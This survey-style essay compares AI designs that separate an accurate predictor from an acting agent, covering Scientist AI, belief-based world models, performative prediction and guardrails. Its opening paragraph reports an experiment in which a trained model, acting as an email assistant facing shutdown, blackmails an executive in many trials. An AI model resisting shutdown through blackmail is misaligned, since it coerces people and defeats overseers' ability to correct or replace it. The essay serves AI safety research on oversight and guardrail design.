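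Sutradhar and Roger compared a description of a goal with an instruction to pursue it. In their scenario, an email assistant called Alex discovers that an executive plans to shut it down, and Alex could blackmail him to prevent it. Their trained version of Qwen3.6-27B used blackmail in 11 of 60 trials when no goal was stated, in 23 when the system prompt told it that its primary goal was to put practical results ahead of ethical concerns, and in 14 when the special field stated as a fact that this was Alex's primary goal. The description had much less effect than the instruction, but this larger model usually treated claims in the field as information from the prompt. A model that had learned the same description from thousands of documents might be more likely to act on it.

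## Designs that keep prediction and action in separate components

When documents about AI systems change how a model behaves, the same network has learned the descriptions and written the replies. Developers can split these jobs between two components. They train one, the predictor, only to be accurate. The other uses the predictor's probabilities to choose actions that serve a goal.

Suppose a household robot has to find a mug, which its owner values at 10 points. By day, the robot scores each place by multiplying 10 by the probability that the mug is there. At night, the owner subtracts 4 points for opening the cupboard or the dishwasher, because either might wake a baby.

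| Place | Probability | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Dishwasher | 0.3 | 3 | −1 |
| Desk | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |

The robot searches the cupboard first by day and the desk first at night, but the probabilities are the same. If the desk is empty, the predictor sets the desk's probability to zero and divides the other two by the remaining 0.8. The cupboard then has a probability of 0.625 and the dishwasher 0.375, whatever the owner wants.

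In the short-story example, we needed to know the rewards to recover the original forecast. Here we can read the forecast before the robot applies any goal to it, and we don't need to infer the robot's world model from its choices.

### World models that an agent can question

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2026) tests a design that separates prediction from action. Most world models for language-model agents only predict what would happen if the agent took some action. Kumar and colleagues argue that this isn't enough when the agent is unsure about the present. For example, a self-driving car might simulate several lane changes, none with a car in its blind spot, and then hit one. If it could ask its world model directly about the blind spot, it would learn that it needed to check.

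Their world model therefore answers questions about the present too. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the agent can ask where an object is, what a container holds or whether it has already searched there, without using up a move. The world model first gives equal probability to every container where the game could have put the object, then updates these probabilities by the same rule as in the mug example. Another program, WALL-E, checks whether a proposed action is possible.

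Kumar and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three games, without further training the language models. They plotted average reward against the share of allowed moves the agent had used. Adding both the beliefs and the action checker improved every agent's rewards and efficiency, and usually worked better than adding either one alone. The gains were substantial in BabyAI, a grid game in which the agent sees only part of the map, but small where Sonnet could already complete most tasks.

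Only some of the improvement came from a record of what the agent had already seen. The two smaller models did consistently better when they could also ask about objects they hadn't found yet. In another test, the game placed objects unevenly, with the second most likely place only 42 per cent as likely as the first. Agents that received a list of possible places without probabilities eventually succeeded about as often as those given probabilities, but took longer.

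The researchers built these world models by hand, using the games' own rules. In one task, Sonnet had to find an egg that the game had put in a garbage can. With only the action checker, Sonnet ran out of moves, partly because it searched places where the game never puts eggs. The belief-based world model excluded those places. An agent in a real kitchen wouldn't have such rules to draw on, so the results show that accurate beliefs are useful, but not how a system could learn them.

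Agents also don't always use a good predictor when they have one. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment or, for questions about pictures, use a video generator. Some models ran a simulation in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The models misused the predictions about 15 per cent of the time, and access to the simulator sometimes made their performance worse.

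### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a much more ambitious predictor, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has two parts. A world model generates theories about causes and gives more weight to those that are short and explain the data well. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

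The proposal's test for a goal is whether a system prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier trained with the ordinary log loss has no such preference, but one that gives double weight to errors on one class does. If the true probability of that class is p, the doubled weight makes the best answer

q = 2p / (1 + p)

A true probability of 30 per cent becomes 46 per cent. The weighting has doubled the odds, just as an exponential tilt could.

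In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose rewriting the training text to record who said what, so that the predictor doesn't adopt the text's mistakes. For example, the false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth would become the true statement that Ptolemy wrote that it does. If half of all people believe a misconception, the predictor can then forecast that half of all people will repeat it and still assign it a low probability of being true.

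*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised design that records most text in this way, with its source and date. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Whenever the data contain a claim x, the system must also consider "x is true" as a possible explanation for why someone made it. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work because a single fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain many people's reports. They treat this as an assumption to test, particularly in subjects with few direct measurements.

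Moral claims get the same treatment, so the data would record that someone said "torture is wrong", which is a descriptive fact whether or not moral claims can be true. Expressions of desire also become evidence about the people who express them. Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the predictor will discover moral truths.

They also forbid any training signal that depends on the consequences of using the predictor's answers. They then prove a limit on the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor:

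probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the risk would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. They don't measure either number, so the strength of the guarantee depends on these arguments.

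*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls an answer honest if it is the one the agent itself thinks most likely, and warns that an agent rewarded for true answers may still be dishonest in situations unlike its training. Bengio and colleagues' partial solution is to make the system state the intermediate claims behind a prediction and give each a probability. They accept that this could miss beliefs the system can't express in words.

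The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and it gives requirements for rewriting the data but no finished method for doing so. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build Scientist AI. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources for training and testing Scientist AI's main components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

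### What a model built for planning leaves out

If a predictor exists to help an agent, it may seem wasteful to train it on anything the agent doesn't need. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that an agent with limited capacity should model only what is useful for planning. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates. A Bellman update estimates how good a state s is from the immediate reward and the value of the states that might come next:

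Σ π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′) ]

The first sum is over actions a and the second over next states s′. The function v gives the value of each next state, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose the robot's shortest route to the desk has a 40 per cent chance of breaking a vase, but its reward does not depend on vases. The next state is worth 5 whether or not the vase breaks, so the average is 5 whatever the probability of breaking it. A model in which the vase never breaks is therefore value equivalent to an accurate one. If the robot has that model and its owner then decides that a broken vase makes the outcome worth −5, the true average becomes 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 1, but the robot's model still gives 5.

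Grimm thinks such models have the advantage that they can be simpler, and that the principle helps to explain the success of programs such as MuZero, which learned to plan in board games and Atari games. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that ordinary methods may waste effort on irrelevant details. This is a good argument when the goal is fixed, as in chess. But a model trained to serve one goal can't be relied on when the goal changes, even if it is in a separate component.

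The definition also suggests a remedy, which is to require the right updates for more goals. Suppose one of the value functions is 1 if the vase breaks and 0 otherwise. A model gets this function's average right only if it assigns the right probability to the vase breaking. Requiring this for every outcome and action amounts to requiring an accurate model, which is the direct aim of training for accuracy.

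### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor with no goal can still affect the world if someone publishes its answers. Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if the published forecast is 50 per cent or less. If the forecast is higher, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99 per cent. Forecasts of 10 per cent and 99 per cent would both be accurate. Researchers call this performative prediction.

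Rewarding accuracy can make the problem worse. If developers score published forecasts by their squared error, the expected error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for a 10 per cent forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for a 99 per cent forecast. Training on these scores would favour the 99 per cent forecast, which ruins the bank, because the failure is easier to predict once the forecast has made it nearly certain. On Shea's account, the forecast would be partly directive, since causing the failure would help explain why the forecast succeeded.

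Scientist AI avoids this incentive by training on a fixed set of past data and treating publication as an action. The predictor answers hypothetical questions of the form "If we published q, how likely would the bank be to fail?" A separate program then looks for a forecast that would still be right after publication:

q = Q(the bank fails | we publish q)

Both 10 and 99 per cent satisfy this equation, so the program has to choose between them using explicit criteria that people can check, such as safety. If no forecast satisfies it, the program can publish the one that comes closest or give no answer.

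This is a good reply because it treats the choice between two accurate forecasts as a decision about which outcome to bring about, but Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to the hypothetical questions is still an open problem. The consequences of past forecasts can also enter a later predictor's data as ordinary observations. That is harmless in itself, but a company that kept only the predictors whose forecasts had led to results it liked would again be selecting predictors for their consequences.

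### Choosing the questions

Someone also has to choose what a predictor predicts, and that choice reflects a goal. In Kumar and colleagues' version of ALFWorld, the world model keeps running probabilities only for the object the task requires, and estimates anything else when the agent asks. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that scientists' interests shape human science and don't consider this a defect.

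A defender of separation can reply that choosing a question doesn't determine its answer. Anscombe's detective might follow a particular shopper because a client is paying him, but his list still has to match what the shopper buys. This is right about individual answers, but a collection of accurate answers can still mislead if, for example, a company asks only how a new drug will affect its profits.

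Keeping norms out is harder when the question itself contains one. LawZero first wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another system's action will cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. In the 2026 design, the guardrail compares the log-odds of harm with and without releasing an answer, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by more than a chosen threshold. For example, if the chance of harm is 1 per cent when the answer is withheld and 5 per cent when it is released, the increase is 1.65.

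The predictor might estimate how likely a parent is to read a teenager's messages, but it can't decide whether reading them would be a harm or how likely a harm must be before an action is blocked. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes blocking an action if it would probably violate any plausible interpretation of a safety rule. This makes the result less dependent on one definition, but people still have to write the rule and set the threshold.

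### The case for a single network

Separating the components can also reduce performance. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to maintain a list of claims about a text game, each labeled from "confirmed" to "unknown", and another to choose actions from that list. The belief model's reward depended partly on accuracy and consistency and partly on the agent's success, so it wasn't trained purely as a predictor. The table gives the average success rate in three games for agents built from two small Qwen models.

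| Design | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Single model trained to act | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Two models trained together | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| The same, but rewarding beliefs only for success | 71.3% | 60.8% |
| Belief model kept fixed while the other learned | 51.3% | 56.7% |

Two models did better than one only when the belief model kept learning. The experiment didn't include a belief model trained only for accuracy, so the last row doesn't show how well such a model would do. Removing the rewards for accuracy and consistency hardly affected the smaller agent's performance but lowered the larger one's by 18.5 points, which suggests that accuracy can help an agent succeed.

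Useful beliefs weren't always good forecasts. The larger model's average squared error fell from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game, which is still worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50 per cent. The scoring may partly explain this, because it treated "unknown" as a probability of zero.

Another argument for a single network is that applying a norm usually requires facts. A nurse who wants to avoid causing unnecessary pain has to know what hurts, notice when a patient is in pain and judge whether a treatment is worth the pain it causes. At each of these steps, a single network can use everything it has learned. With two components, the one that acts must send the right queries to the other and interpret the results, so it needs substantial knowledge of its own.

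If the acting component is a language model, it already has expectations about the world, as Sonnet did about where to find eggs. Its own training may have distorted those expectations, and the model can rely on them instead of the predictor. Qian and colleagues found that agents sometimes relied on their own confident reasoning over the simulator. Separation can therefore protect the predictor from the agent's goals, but it doesn't ensure that the agent acts on accurate beliefs.

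Defenders of Scientist AI reply that the component that proposes ideas or actions doesn't have to be neutral if a neutral predictor checks its proposals. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the predictor could also be the basis for an agent with similar guarantees. The original proposal warned that repeatedly asking a predictor what an agent would do to achieve a goal, and then doing it, turns the whole system into an agent. The safety argument in the 2026 paper doesn't cover agents built on the predictor.

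As a compromise, developers can keep a single network that acts and add a separate predictor as a guardrail to check it. But the original proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks, and the 2026 design doesn't start from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. So developers would have to train a second leading model from scratch and run it alongside the first.
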